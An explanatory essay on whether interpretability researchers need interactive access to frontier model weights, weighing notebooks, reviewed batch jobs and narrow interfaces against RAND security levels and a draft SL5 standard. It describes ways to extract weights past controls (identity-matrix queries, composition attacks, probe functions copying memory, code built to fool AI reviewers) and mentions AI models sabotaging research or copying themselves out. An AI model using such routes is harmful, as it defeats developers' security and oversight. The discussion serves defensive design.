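# Does Interpretability Research Need Interactive Access to Raw Model Weights?

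## Weights, activations and the ways a researcher can work with them

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another by repeated multiplication and addition. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets them through many small adjustments on example data, and they then determine what the model computes. Some interpretability researchers read the weights directly, usually in interactive sessions where they use each result to choose the next question. The weights are also the asset most worth stealing from the companies that build the most capable models, because anyone who copies them has the model. Researchers and security staff therefore disagree about how freely anyone should work with the weights.

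Suppose a researcher at such a company wants to know which words one attention head links. An attention head is a small component of a language model that carries information from earlier words to later ones, and this one is in the model's first layer. The researcher opens a session on the machine that holds the model, multiplies a few matrices of weights together to get a score for every pair of words in the vocabulary, and sorts the resulting table to find the strongest links. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, searched tables of this kind in small models. Their findings included heads that complete split words. The models stored "Ralph" as one piece when a space came before it and as "R" plus "alph" when none did. When a bare "R" appeared after an earlier "Ralph", some heads linked the two and made "alph" more likely to come next.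 A researcher who then wants to know whether the head treats place names the same way can check with one more line of code.

The company's security officer objects to the interactive session, not to the researcher's question. A person who can run any code with access to the weights can run code that copies them, and nobody can check in advance a command that the researcher has not yet thought of. The officer would rather receive a finished program, test it, and run it without the researcher present. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same rule, in draft, for the most dangerous models.

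### Inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words; three English words make about four tokens. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table called the token embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and there is one for each token in the text. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities for the next token.

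McCormick (2025) compares the arrangement to an assembly line on which each module tweaks the vector as it goes past. In the notation of *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the residual stream after layer ℓ is h(ℓ) = h(0) + ΣΔh, where h(0) is the starting vector and ΣΔh is the sum of the updates that components have added so far. A component can affect those in later layers only through this sum. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

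Two kinds of component add to the stream. Feed-forward blocks, also called MLPs, process each token's vector separately. Attention heads move information between tokens, and each layer has many of them working in parallel. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that a head computes a score for the current token and each one before it, then converts the scores into proportions that add up to one. The head blends information from those tokens in those proportions and adds the blend to the current token's stream. Each head does this with four weight matrices. The query and key matrices together determine the scores (researchers call their product the QK circuit), while the value and output matrices determine what the head copies and in what form (the OV circuit). A head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions.

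The weights are the entries of the embedding table, the head matrices and the feed-forward matrices, and they stay the same whatever text the model processes. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text, including the residual stream vectors, the attention proportions and the output of each head. Weights are like the formulas in a spreadsheet, and activations are like the values that those formulas produce when someone enters data.

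Interpretability researchers want to explain in human terms how a model's weights and activations produce its behaviour. Elhage and colleagues compared mechanistic interpretability to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They hoped it would help explain safety problems in existing models and perhaps anticipate problems in future ones, since developers and users keep discovering unexpected behaviour years after training. Their own results came from models with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks. GPT-3 had 96 attention layers alternating with feed-forward blocks, and they wrote that researchers were still a long way from fully reverse engineering such a model.

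### Running the model and reading its matrices

To study activations, a researcher runs the model on some text and records what happens at chosen points. The researcher can also change these activations, for example by setting one component's output to zero (ablation), and check how the prediction changes. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes a tool that the AI company Anthropic built for this. Its users attach small functions to named points inside a model, and each function can save the numbers passing through or replace them. They routinely run up to millions of passages through a model and keep the ten tokens that most activate each neuron in the feed-forward blocks. The results cover only the texts that were run, so they miss any behaviour that none of those texts triggers.

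A researcher can study weights without running the model. The table of word links in the opening example comes from multiplying matrices, and it covers every pair of tokens, including pairs that no test text contains. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on a vocabulary of 32 tokens, then rewrote the weight matrices so that individual entries could be read as attention scores. The rewritten matrices were enough to work out the model's attention scores and outputs for any possible input.

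With a vocabulary of 32, a table is small enough to read in full. With about 50,000 tokens, one table for one head has roughly 2.5 billion entries, so a researcher can search it for large values but cannot read it all. A small value can also mislead, because another head may already do the same job. A head deep in the model receives vectors that many earlier layers have altered, so a table built from raw tokens describes it less accurately than it describes a head in the first layer.

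In practice, researchers mix work on weights with work on activations. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats the residual stream as a common coordinate system for both, with attention heads and single neurons as the units. The Garçon tool has one command for attaching a recording function and another for fetching a weight matrix by name. A rule that let one group of researchers handle activations and another handle weights would split many projects between the two groups.

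### Why developers guard the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, argues for protecting weights. Training a leading model takes computing power, data and unpublished methods, and the weights are the result. The report cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while using a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens by RAND's figures. Someone who stole the weights would also need the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from them.

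In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the RAND report's first author added that theft also removes the developer's safeguards. The developer can't monitor a model running on someone else's machines, and further training can remove its refusals. Nevo also gave a calculation that is particularly relevant to researchers. If 50 employees can read the full weights, and the company is 98 percent sure that each one won't leak them, the chance that nobody does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third, so the chance of a leak is almost two-thirds. The 98 percent is an illustration and the calculation treats the 50 people as independent, but every additional person with full access adds risk even if the exact numbers differ.

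RAND sorted defences into five security levels according to the attackers they should stop.

| Level | Attackers that the system should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks sent out at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
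| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for interpretability because SL3 is where the threat model begins to include insiders, such as researchers. At SL3, RAND already rules out direct read access to the weights, even for authorised staff. It notes that popular software for interpretability research doesn't meet this requirement because it gives users the full weights. RAND judged that no one could reach SL5 in 2024.

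Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic were still only at or just below level 3, according to a Financial Times story that Faisal (2026) summarises in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Anthropic had just delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the delay was mainly to improve the security around the weights and the model's alignment. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. So the stricter rules are mostly plans, and there is still time to argue about what they should permit.

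Weights are also easier to control tightly than most secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with design know-how, which is spread across documents, conversations and people's memories. A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers and monitor the data leaving them.

It also helps that a single attention head is small compared with the whole model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. If a head is 128 wide and the residual stream has 10,000 dimensions, each of the head's four matrices has 1.28 million entries. Together they hold about 5 million parameters and take up 10 megabytes, or around one part in 200,000 of the model. To build the table of word links, the researcher also needs the token embedding, which at 50,000 tokens adds another gigabyte. The finished table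 would take up 5 gigabytes, but the researcher may need to take away only the thousand strongest links, which fit into about 10 kilobytes with two token numbers and a score for each.

### Notebooks, batch jobs and narrow interfaces

The researcher in the opening example was using a notebook, a document in which a person types a few lines of code, runs them, and sees the result underneath. The model stays loaded between commands, so each new question takes only as long as typing it and computing the answer. Working this way, in a notebook or a similar tool, is called an interactive session.

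A batch job is a complete program that the researcher submits. It runs without the researcher and returns the results later. The security officer was asking for a reviewed batch job, where somebody must test and approve the code before it runs on the weights.

Under a narrow interface, a service holds the weights, and the researcher sends it requests rather than code. The service performs only a limited set of operations, such as running the model on a given text and returning the activations from one layer. The security team checks those operations once, when it builds the service, and the researcher can then use them without further approval.

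Interactivity and raw weight access are separate properties, and arrangements exist with both, either one, or neither. Work is interactive when a short request brings a prompt answer. Raw weight access is the ability to load the weight matrices and run any code on them. Arguments about these arrangements often conflate the two properties.

| | With raw weight access | Without raw weight access |
|---|---|---|
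| **Interactive** | A notebook with the model loaded, in which the researcher multiplies any matrices and sees the result at once | A narrow interface that returns activations within seconds of receiving a text |
| **Not interactive** | A batch job that loads one head's matrices, builds the table of word links and delivers the top thousand the next day | A file of ten thousand prompts left overnight with a service that returns only the model's answers |

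A researcher's distance from the machine is also separate from the kind of access they have. Elhage and colleagues ran Garçon on remote servers and connected to it from notebooks. The servers accepted arbitrary Python code and returned weight matrices on request, so Garçon belongs in the top left of the table, along with a notebook on the same machine.

A researcher can also sometimes analyze the weights without raw access to them. A narrow interface could include an operation that builds the table of word links for any head and returns the strongest entries. But if the table shows something odd that calls for a calculation nobody planned, the researcher has to wait for the security team to add it.

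The officer's worry about copying is mainly about the left-hand column, and the researcher's worry about losing momentum is about the bottom row. Review connects the two. If a person must approve every new piece of code that runs on the weights, the researcher can't get an immediate answer from new code, however fast the machine is. Turnaround time, the wait between submitting a question and seeing the answer, then includes both the reviewer's time and the computer's. If each review takes one working day, ten questions that each depend on the previous answer take two working weeks.

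## The case for open-ended interactive access

The case for open-ended sessions starts from the fact that an interpretability project can easily involve ten or more questions that depend on one another, and the researcher usually can't list them at the start. Nanda, who had by then supervised more than 20 papers in mechanistic interpretability, makes most of this case in *My Research Process* (2025), as advice to other researchers. The advice is about how to do good research quickly and doesn't discuss security.

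### Why nobody can write the program in advance

At the start of a project, the researcher doesn't know what structure the model contains. One example of an opening question, from Nanda's *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), is what changes inside a language model when its developer trains it to chat. At this stage the researcher has no hypothesis to test, and may not know which questions are worth asking.

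Each result changes the next question. Suppose a researcher builds the table of word links for an unfamiliar attention head. If the strongest links join the two halves of split words, the obvious next step is to check whether the head also makes the second half more likely. If they join closing brackets to opening ones, the question is whether the head matches pairs or just finds the most recent bracket. If the links look random, the head may respond to something the table leaves out, or the code may have a bug.

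A program needs a branch for each result that the researcher foresees, and the number of branches grows quickly. With four reasonable next steps after every result, ten rounds produce 4¹⁰ paths, or just over a million, and those are only the paths that somebody thought of. Nanda advises researchers at this stage to put most of their probability on "something I haven't thought of yet". With more computers, the researcher could run all four next steps at once, but would still have to look at the results before planning the next round. Nanda therefore tells researchers to keep track of their feedback loops, meaning the time from having an idea for an experiment to seeing its result. A project needs many of these loops one after another, so each should be as short as possible.

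Researchers test fewer hypotheses when answers are slow. To take made-up but plausible numbers, suppose a researcher thinks for 20 minutes between queries. If answers are instant, an eight-hour day has room for 24 queries. A two-minute wait for each answer reduces that only to about 22, but a wait until the next day reduces it to one.

Mistakes also go unnoticed for longer without interactive access. Nanda isn't too worried if researchers believe something false for a while during exploration, as long as they keep trying to disprove it and see plenty of varied information. A researcher working interactively who loads the matrix for the wrong layer will probably notice when the second plot contradicts the first. If the same mistake is in an overnight job that runs thirty analyses, all thirty will be wrong.

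This point about mistakes is the weakest part of the argument. Nanda also estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough, and warns that people who rush can introduce bugs that slow them down later. Interpretability researchers already have short feedback loops, so if the estimate is even roughly right for their field, quick looks miss many errors. A colleague who read the code before it ran might catch some of them.

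### Which parts of a project need quick answers

*How I Think About My Research Process* divides a project into four stages. The researcher chooses a problem (ideation), gathers information about it (exploration), tests particular hypotheses (understanding), and finally reduces the findings to a few well-supported claims and writes them up (distillation).

Nanda calls fast feedback and flexible tools "absolutely crucial" during exploration, when the researcher runs many small experiments, plots the data in different ways and follows up on anything that looks odd. Beginners often get stuck at this stage because they think they should already have a hypothesis and a clear next step. Exploration can easily take up more than half of a project.

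By the understanding stage, the researcher has a claim to test, such as that chat models store a summary of the user's request at the marker that ends the user's turn. The researcher could write much of this test in advance and submit it for review. But researchers often return to exploration because a result is strange or the hypothesis turns out to make no sense. Later, a long and conclusive experiment becomes worthwhile, and Nanda suggests that efficient, robust code may then be more useful than flexible code.

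A simple experiment on a small model takes minutes, sometimes seconds, and Nanda counts this speed as one of the big advantages of mechanistic interpretability over other kinds of machine learning research. He calls coding in a notebook a "lifesaver" and advises newcomers to aim for a new plot every few minutes when the experiments allow it, and to try another approach after two hours without learning anything. If results took a day to come back, those two hours would pass before the first one arrived.

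Researchers therefore need speed mostly in the early stages. A company could allow notebooks for exploration and require reviewed batch jobs for the final experiments without slowing researchers much. But this compromise would do little for security, because researchers' code is hardest to predict during exploration.

### Garçon, Anthropic's tool of 2021

Anthropic had already built Garçon, a research tool for quick access to models. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues, who included Nanda, described it as a way of "poking at" models broadly and flexibly. They could do this with a small model in an ordinary notebook, but the largest models didn't fit on one graphics processor (GPU), or even on one computer with several, and there was no obvious way to work on them from a notebook. Garçon was meant to make that possible.

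A researcher started a server by giving it a name and the location of a model. The software detected the other settings, including the number of GPUs. One process ran on each GPU, and all the processes carried out the same commands in step. One of them also took requests from researchers and gathered the results. Several people could share a server. Servers launched from a notebook shut down after an hour without use. The tool was only about 1,000 lines of code, but it relied heavily on Anthropic's existing systems.

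Researchers attached small functions, called probe functions, to the model and wrote them in ordinary Python. They could write a new one mid-session and send it to the server, which ran whatever code it contained. Elhage and colleagues said they chose this design over just sending back activations because an experiment often involved tens of gigabytes of data, while the researcher might want only the values for one token or a single summary number. Calculating the summary on the server avoided moving the rest. A function could also keep a running record over many texts. To find each neuron's top ten tokens, for example, it updated a short list as the model processed the texts. Sending back every activation would have made this search orders of magnitude slower.

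In 2021, Anthropic's interpretability researchers could download model weights directly from storage, which is the kind of access that RAND's security level 3 rules out. The `get_parameter` command, which fetched a weight matrix, only saved them from switching tools. Removing it wouldn't have stopped them from copying the weights, because a probe function could have copied them from the server's memory.

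The team judged its tools by "time to first plot", the time a researcher waits to see the first graph from a new experiment. It borrowed the measure from users of the programming language Julia. Loading even a mid-sized model onto a GPU could be slow, so the team kept commonly used models running on servers constantly. The team eventually used Garçon for essentially all its interpretability work, and other teams at Anthropic also used it for occasional exploration.

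This is good evidence that researchers valued quick, flexible access, since they chose Garçon even for models small enough to load in a notebook. It is weaker evidence about weights, because Elhage and colleagues didn't report how often anyone fetched a weight matrix, and their worked examples involve reading or changing activations. They had also written a simpler, less capable version, `easy_garcon`, for studying the activations a single text produces in the model, and they found it sufficient for many experiments.

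Little is public about what happened to Garçon afterwards. An early version of Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Interpretability* described it as a tool for accessing the internals of language models from a Jupyter notebook. The 2026 version still lists building Garçon among typical projects, but describes it as a tool for extracting activations. It is unclear from the new wording whether researchers can still fetch weight matrices with it. The team also runs a customised system for editing activations while a model is processing text. For researchers elsewhere, Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing* release includes a notebook and an interactive display. Users can change the strength of features, which are patterns of activation that stand for particular concepts, and watch how the output changes. These tools work on small open models such as Gemma-2-2b, whose weights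 don't need protecting.

### What researchers said in interviews

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed 12 researchers about what access they needed and reviewed 66 papers on AI safety. Most interviews lasted about half an hour, and only two interviewees named interpretability as their research area.

Of the 25 interpretability papers in the review, 14 studied models that the researchers or their employers had built, nine studied open models and two used a mixture. None relied only on an API, an online interface that lets a program send text to a model and receive its output. This is consistent with interpretability researchers needing to see inside models, but it doesn't show which internals they need, because commercial APIs at the time exposed almost none. The papers that looked inside models used activations slightly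 more often than weights.

Bucknall and Trager concluded that interpretability needs the most comprehensive access of the four research areas they studied, including the ability to inspect and change both weights and activations. One interviewee told them "you'd need everything", including full code access to the model. The interviewee thought an API might be enough one day, but not yet.

Another interviewee gave a technical reason. Some researchers believe that a model stores a memory in its weights as a low-rank pattern, which a few vectors can describe. They test this by editing the weights and checking whether the memory changes. To do so, they have to pass gradients through a layer, which means calculating how a small change in each number would affect the result. The interviewee said that some of this work requires algebra on quantities that reveal as much as the weights themselves.

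An interviewee who had done similar work came to a different conclusion. Their team had looked for the weight matrix to edit to change a model's answer to a question, but had never read anything off the weights themselves. The interviewee imagined a service that took the question, the current answer, the desired answer and an algorithm, then applied the algorithm to different parts of the model. The service would reveal some of the model's architecture, such as the number of layers, but the researcher wouldn't have to see the matrices. Another interviewee said that all the techniques were based on activations anyway.

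These are a few anonymous opinions from 2023, and the people who knew most about editing weights disagreed about whether they needed to see the weights. The published answers cover what researchers can access inside a model, but none covers how soon results come back. When Bucknall and Trager recommended features for a research API, they left out access to weights and activations because these were sensitive and the methods that used them were immature.

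### The missing step from fast feedback to raw weights

The argument from unpredictable next steps shows that researchers need quick answers, at least while they explore. To show that they also need raw weight access, its supporters must add that the questions that come up often require running new code on the protected model's weights, and that no quick service could answer them instead.

Researchers can use familiar operations to answer questions that nobody predicted. For example, to find out whether an attention head treats place names like split words, a researcher needs the same table as before but looks at different rows. A service that could build such tables, run texts and replace activations would let researchers answer many questions that its designers never thought of.

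Supporters of raw access can reply that some questions, perhaps the most interesting ones, need a calculation the service doesn't offer. The service's owners could add more general operations, such as multiplying any weight matrix by a matrix the researcher supplies. But if that operation were unrestricted, any user could supply the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and get the original weights back. It therefore matters how often researchers need operations this general, and that depends on the analysis.

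The premise also requires the work to happen on the protected model. Nanda advises researchers to write and test code on the smallest model they can before moving to the one that interests them, and they could do that early work on an open model without security restrictions. But an open model can't stand in for the protected one if it lacks the behaviour they want to study. Seven of the 12 people Bucknall and Trager interviewed mentioned abilities that appear only in larger models. One wanted to study how a model keeps track of a statement such as "let X denote sunflowers", which GPT-4 handled easily and open models of the time did not. Open models have since become far more capable, so that example is dated, but a new ability may still appear first in a protected model.

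Safety audits give a stronger reason to work on the protected model, because an audit has to examine the model that the company plans to release. In 2023, interviewees described interpretability techniques as too immature for the largest models, but Anthropic now applies interpretability in audits of its most capable models, with real deadlines. An audit doesn't always need an open-ended session. If the auditors run the same checks on every model, they can write and review the code beforehand, but they need to explore the model freely when a check turns up something unexpected.

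Another 2026 job advertisement, Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*, comes closest to asserting the whole premise. It states that interpretability research requires deep access to frontier models and a high degree of flexibility, but gives no argument for this. The interviewee who wanted "everything" made a similar assertion. The interviewee who described editing weights gave a reason, but it applied only to that kind of research and didn't mention speed.

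Other works treat raw access as background, and none argues outright that exploration needs both quick answers and raw weights. Elhage and colleagues offered weight matrices through Garçon because it was convenient. Nanda recommends notebooks to people who mostly study open models, where reading the weights creates no security problem. One of the tools he suggests, NNsight, can also run experiments on a remote model without giving the researcher custody of the weights, according to *NDIF resilient ecosystem*.

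Anthropic evidently thinks it can reconcile the two sides. The person it hires may build a hardened environment where researchers experiment directly on the weights of frontier models, and the company expects a good design to improve both security and productivity. The job advertisement doesn't specify whether researchers would work there in a notebook or submit code for approval first.

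## The case for reviewed batch jobs

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would let researchers analyse the weights of the most dangerous models only with tested and digitally signed code, never in a notebook. It is the clearest statement of the case for reviewed batch jobs, although only a few lines of it concern interpretability.

### The draft standard and its authors

Six members of the SL5 Task Force, a project of the American nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, wrote version 0.1 of the SL5 standard. It came out in March 2026 and appeared as a preprint in May. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group says its mission is to make it possible for American AI companies to reach RAND's security level 5 within months of choosing to, and it acknowledges that they must stay productive as they do so. The draft standard sets 2028 or 2029 as the target. Security engineers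 from leading AI companies contributed to it. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with a note that a listing doesn't imply endorsement.

The paper assumes a state-backed attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. They can work for years, spend up to $1 billion, and use access that their government has built up over decades. Some of these attacks are expected to come through insiders. The paper also treats an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider, though this version has no measures aimed specifically at such models. A notebook user could well be an AI model, because the paper is written mainly for companies close to automating AI research, where models write and run experiments themselves.

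The document has no legal force. It is a preliminary draft, expected to change significantly, and it concentrates on measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips. This may explain why it contains so little about a researcher's working day.

### Rules for the weight enclave

The draft takes a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency, and adds guidance to some of them. One control, SC-7(21), covers isolation and sets up the weight enclave. A company's SL5 network would have no connection to any outside network, and the enclave would be a further isolated part of that network. It would sit in a single facility and run as little software as possible. The enclave would hold "covered models", those the company judges capable enough to need SL5 protection, and every system that needs direct access to their weights.

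The paper lists mechanistic interpretability as work that needs this access, along with training, fine-tuning and ordinary inference. It therefore agrees with the researchers who say interpretability needs the weights. But it doesn't distinguish between analyses that read weight matrices and those that only record activations, so both would run in the enclave under the same rules.

CM-7(5), the control on authorised software, bans interactive coding. The enclave's machines block every program that isn't on an approved list, and all code must be tested and signed before it enters. A digital signature is a number computed from the code with a secret key, and it no longer matches if anyone changes a single character. Another control, SI-7(15), requires the AI chips to check signatures before they run anything.

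CM-7(5) refers to SA-11 for the developer testing. In SA-11, NIST asks developers to plan their tests, keep evidence of the results and fix the flaws they find, and mentions methods such as manual code review and automated analysis. But the guidance that Thiergart and colleagues add covers hardware, including counterfeit detection and physical inspection, and not a forty-line research script. Each company would have to decide how thoroughly to test such a script, and that decision would largely determine how long researchers wait.

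SC-7(10) adds a hardware cap on the rate at which data can leave the enclave, so that even an undetected thief would need an impractically long time to get the weights out. The draft gives no figure for the cap. Companies are supposed to base it on the size of their model and the attackers they expect, and the specific thresholds are listed as an open question.

Even if the outbound limit works, a ban on notebooks might add some protection. The draft gives only a brief reason, which is that running nothing but signed code leaves attackers fewer openings. Its aim of protecting models from tampering as well as theft suggests a second. An outbound limit wouldn't stop someone from planting a hidden behaviour in a model, because that requires changing the weights but not sending them anywhere. A reviewer might notice a script that writes to the weights. A company could also prevent such changes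 by giving notebooks a read-only copy, an option the draft doesn't discuss.

The best technical argument for fixing the whole program in advance is the risk of what the paper calls composition attacks, in which an attacker combines operations that are each harmless on their own. Suppose one approved operation picks a row out of a matrix and another writes a list of numbers to a results file. An analyst needs both, but a loop that alternates them copies out the entire matrix. The paper suggests that the chip's built-in software could check that operations run in an approved order, or that engineers could fuse several operations into one block and verify the block as a whole. Both defenses require the order to be known before the work starts, and a researcher working in a notebook doesn't know it yet. Current AI chips have no such protection, and the paper lists its feasibility for interpretability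 as an open question.

### One question, from script to result

Take the researcher who wants the table of word links for one attention head, and suppose the head belongs to a covered model. The draft doesn't describe a research project, but its controls imply roughly these steps:

1. The researcher goes to a secured room, because every access point to the SL5 network must be in one. The room allows no wireless devices. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Anyone else has to wait until an escort is free.
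2. The researcher writes the script outside the enclave and can't try it on the real weights. This takes longer than typing commands in a notebook, because the script has to cope with errors unaided and the researcher must decide beforehand what to save.
3. If the script needs something from outside the network, such as a list of place names or a new software library, that material goes to a separate staging area for automated screening (AC-4). Anything the screening flags stays there, possibly until a person has looked at it.
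4. Reviewers test the script. The wait depends on the company's rules and on how many other scripts are in the queue. If they find a fault, the script goes back to the researcher.
5. Someone with the authority to do so signs the script. Any later correction, even to the label on a graph, invalidates the signature and sends the script back to the reviewers.
6. Two people approve the run, if the company counts it among the operations that need double approval (AC-3(2)). For operations on weights, at least one of them must hold the highest clearance. Both have to be available.
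7. The job waits for free chips and runs. The multiplication itself takes about a second.
8. The results leave through the outbound limit. A list of the thousand strongest links would get through quickly under almost any cap, but the full table of 5 gigabytes might not.

If the list shows strong links between unrelated words, the researcher will probably want a calculation that the script doesn't contain, and will have to go back to step 2.

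The draft doesn't address whether the company treats a change of settings as new code, which greatly affects how long a series of experiments takes. A script that takes the layer and head numbers as settings could pass review once and then run on every head in the model. Suppose new code takes two working days and a rerun with different settings takes an hour. Ten questions in a row then take 20 working days if each needs new code, but only about seven if three of them do. Companies therefore have a good reason to approve flexible scripts. They still have to limit which settings a script accepts, because a signed program that accepts any command as a setting gives researchers the same access as a notebook.

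Review helps the research itself by catching some bugs and by leaving a signed script, which is an exact record of the analysis that colleagues can run again.

The draft gives no turnaround time for any of these steps and no estimate of how much the rules would hinder research. It does say that the outbound limit might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and it invites readers to suggest ways around the problem. It raises no similar concern about interpretability, although its stated goals include operational effectiveness as well as security, and it says requirements would change in response to evidence. A company could shorten step 4 by using an AI model as the reviewer, but the draft warns that attackers may write code designed to fool one.

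This gap is serious because delays of even a few weeks matter to AI companies. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week postponement "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a company would want to know whether a safety investigation under these rules takes two days or two months.

### Exploring on a stand-in model

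Supporters of review can fairly argue that it still allows exploration. Researchers can explore in a notebook on a stand-in model, whose theft would matter less, and submit code for the protected model only when the analysis is finished. Thiergart and colleagues don't describe this workflow for interpretability, but their rules allow for it. They keep lower-risk models outside the weight enclave and want the rest of the SL5 network to support rapid prototyping.

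In the word-link example, the researcher would build the table for every head in the stand-in and notice that one of them matches closing brackets to opening ones. The researcher would then devise a score for bracket matching, try it on the other heads and fix the bugs. The reviewers would see one script instead of dozens of exploratory commands. The script would calculate this score for every head in the protected model and return the top ten, with a sample of the strongest links for each.

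The stand-in could be one of the company's own smaller models, which probably shares the protected model's tokens, general design and much of its training data. It could also be an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The best of these are now close to the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open-weight model's score on a general capability index. On 3 December 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

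Three months is probably optimistic for this purpose. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer gap in cybersecurity, an ability that could easily lead a company to classify a model as covered. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, and those are the models that most need an enclave.

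### When the protected model is different inside

None of these figures measures whether two models work the same way. A benchmark counts right answers, and two models can reach the same answer through different circuits, meaning groups of components that together do one job. The models may also split text into different tokens, so that one needs an attention head to complete a word that is a single token in the other. Even if a company trained the same design twice from different random starting weights, the same job could end up in different heads. Simple circuits, such as those that continue a repeated phrase, may well exist in most transformers, but a researcher can't assume that a newly discovered circuit in the stand-in also exists in the protected model.

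Code therefore carries over more reliably than findings do. If the bracket-matching script gives one head in the protected model a very high score, the researcher has a result after a single submission. If every score is low, the protected model may have no such head, split the task among several heads, or represent brackets in a form that the score misses. Distinguishing these possibilities takes new code, so the researcher ends up exploring the protected model through the review queue.

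Researchers can prepare for surprises by having each job return more than they expect to need, though the outbound limit restricts how much it can return. Thiergart and colleagues advise companies to save capacity by aggregating results inside the enclave and extracting only the necessary information, but an average over a thousand heads can hide the one odd head that researchers would have wanted to investigate next. A job could instead leave its detailed results in the enclave for later jobs to search, which would save computing time, but any new search code would still need review.

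The definition of a covered model makes the problem worse. A company's smaller models stay outside the enclave because they haven't passed the capability threshold, so they probably lack the abilities that make the protected model dangerous. An open-weight model may have those abilities some months later, which could be soon enough for a long-term study but too late for an audit before release.

Stand-ins therefore help most with developing a method or checking for a known circuit. The draft has no fast route for someone who needs to find out why a particular model did something unexpected. NIST tells organisations to consider the risks of requiring double approval when an immediate response is needed for safety, but leaves them to decide what to do.

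### Code from outside the company

Researchers outside the company usually have no interactive access to the protected model's weights, so reviewed batch jobs would give them more access than they have now. In *Labs should give deeper model access to independent safety researchers*, Stein-Perlman (2024) suggested that interpretability researchers send code to an AI company, which would run it on the model and send back the results. He marked the idea as speculative and listed it with other kinds of deeper access, such as permission to fine-tune a model and access to its activations. He wrote that companies should restrict access that would effectively leak the weights, but that they could give limited access to a moderate number of safety researchers and still keep control of the model.

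The post doesn't explain how a company would check the code. Under the SL5 draft, an outsider's script would count as external data, so it would be screened before it joined the same queue as the employees' scripts. The outsider would probably know less about how the model is laid out and make more mistakes that show up only when the script runs. A company could reduce these mistakes by supplying a dummy model with matrices of the right shapes, filled with random numbers, if it were willing to disclose the shapes.

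Stein-Perlman also points out that companies don't want headlines about researchers getting a model to do scary things. A company that reviews every script learns what a researcher is looking for before the job runs, and it could use a security review to delay or reject a study that might embarrass it. Outside researchers would therefore need the company to commit in advance to a maximum turnaround time and a list of acceptable reasons for refusing a job.

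## The case for a narrow remote interface

Reviewing scripts takes time because each one is new, whereas a narrow interface needs checking only once. Researchers can then send it requests from their notebooks without waiting for review. Proponents think this could keep most interpretability work interactive without giving researchers access to the weight matrices.

### Research that can do without the weights

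Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a broader version of this argument in *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* in October 2025. He suggested that most machine learning research at the leading AI companies could go ahead without direct access to the weights of their most capable models. His informed guess was that 90 percent of the researchers there who fine-tune models (train an existing model further) run their scripts on machines that can read the weights. If he is right, many of them have access that their work doesn't require.

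He changed his mind because of Tinker, a fine-tuning service that Thinking Machines had released the week before. According to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025), it handles open-weight models ranging from small ones to large ones such as Qwen-235B-A22B. Older fine-tuning services took a customer's data and ran a training method chosen by the provider, whereas Tinker offers smaller steps that users can combine. A user creates a LoRA, which is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The user then sends examples and a formula for scoring the model's outputs, and the server calculates how to adjust the LoRA to improve the score. Other commands apply the adjustment, generate text from the adjusted model and download the LoRA. With these operations, researchers can write most of the usual training methods themselves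 without seeing the original weights.

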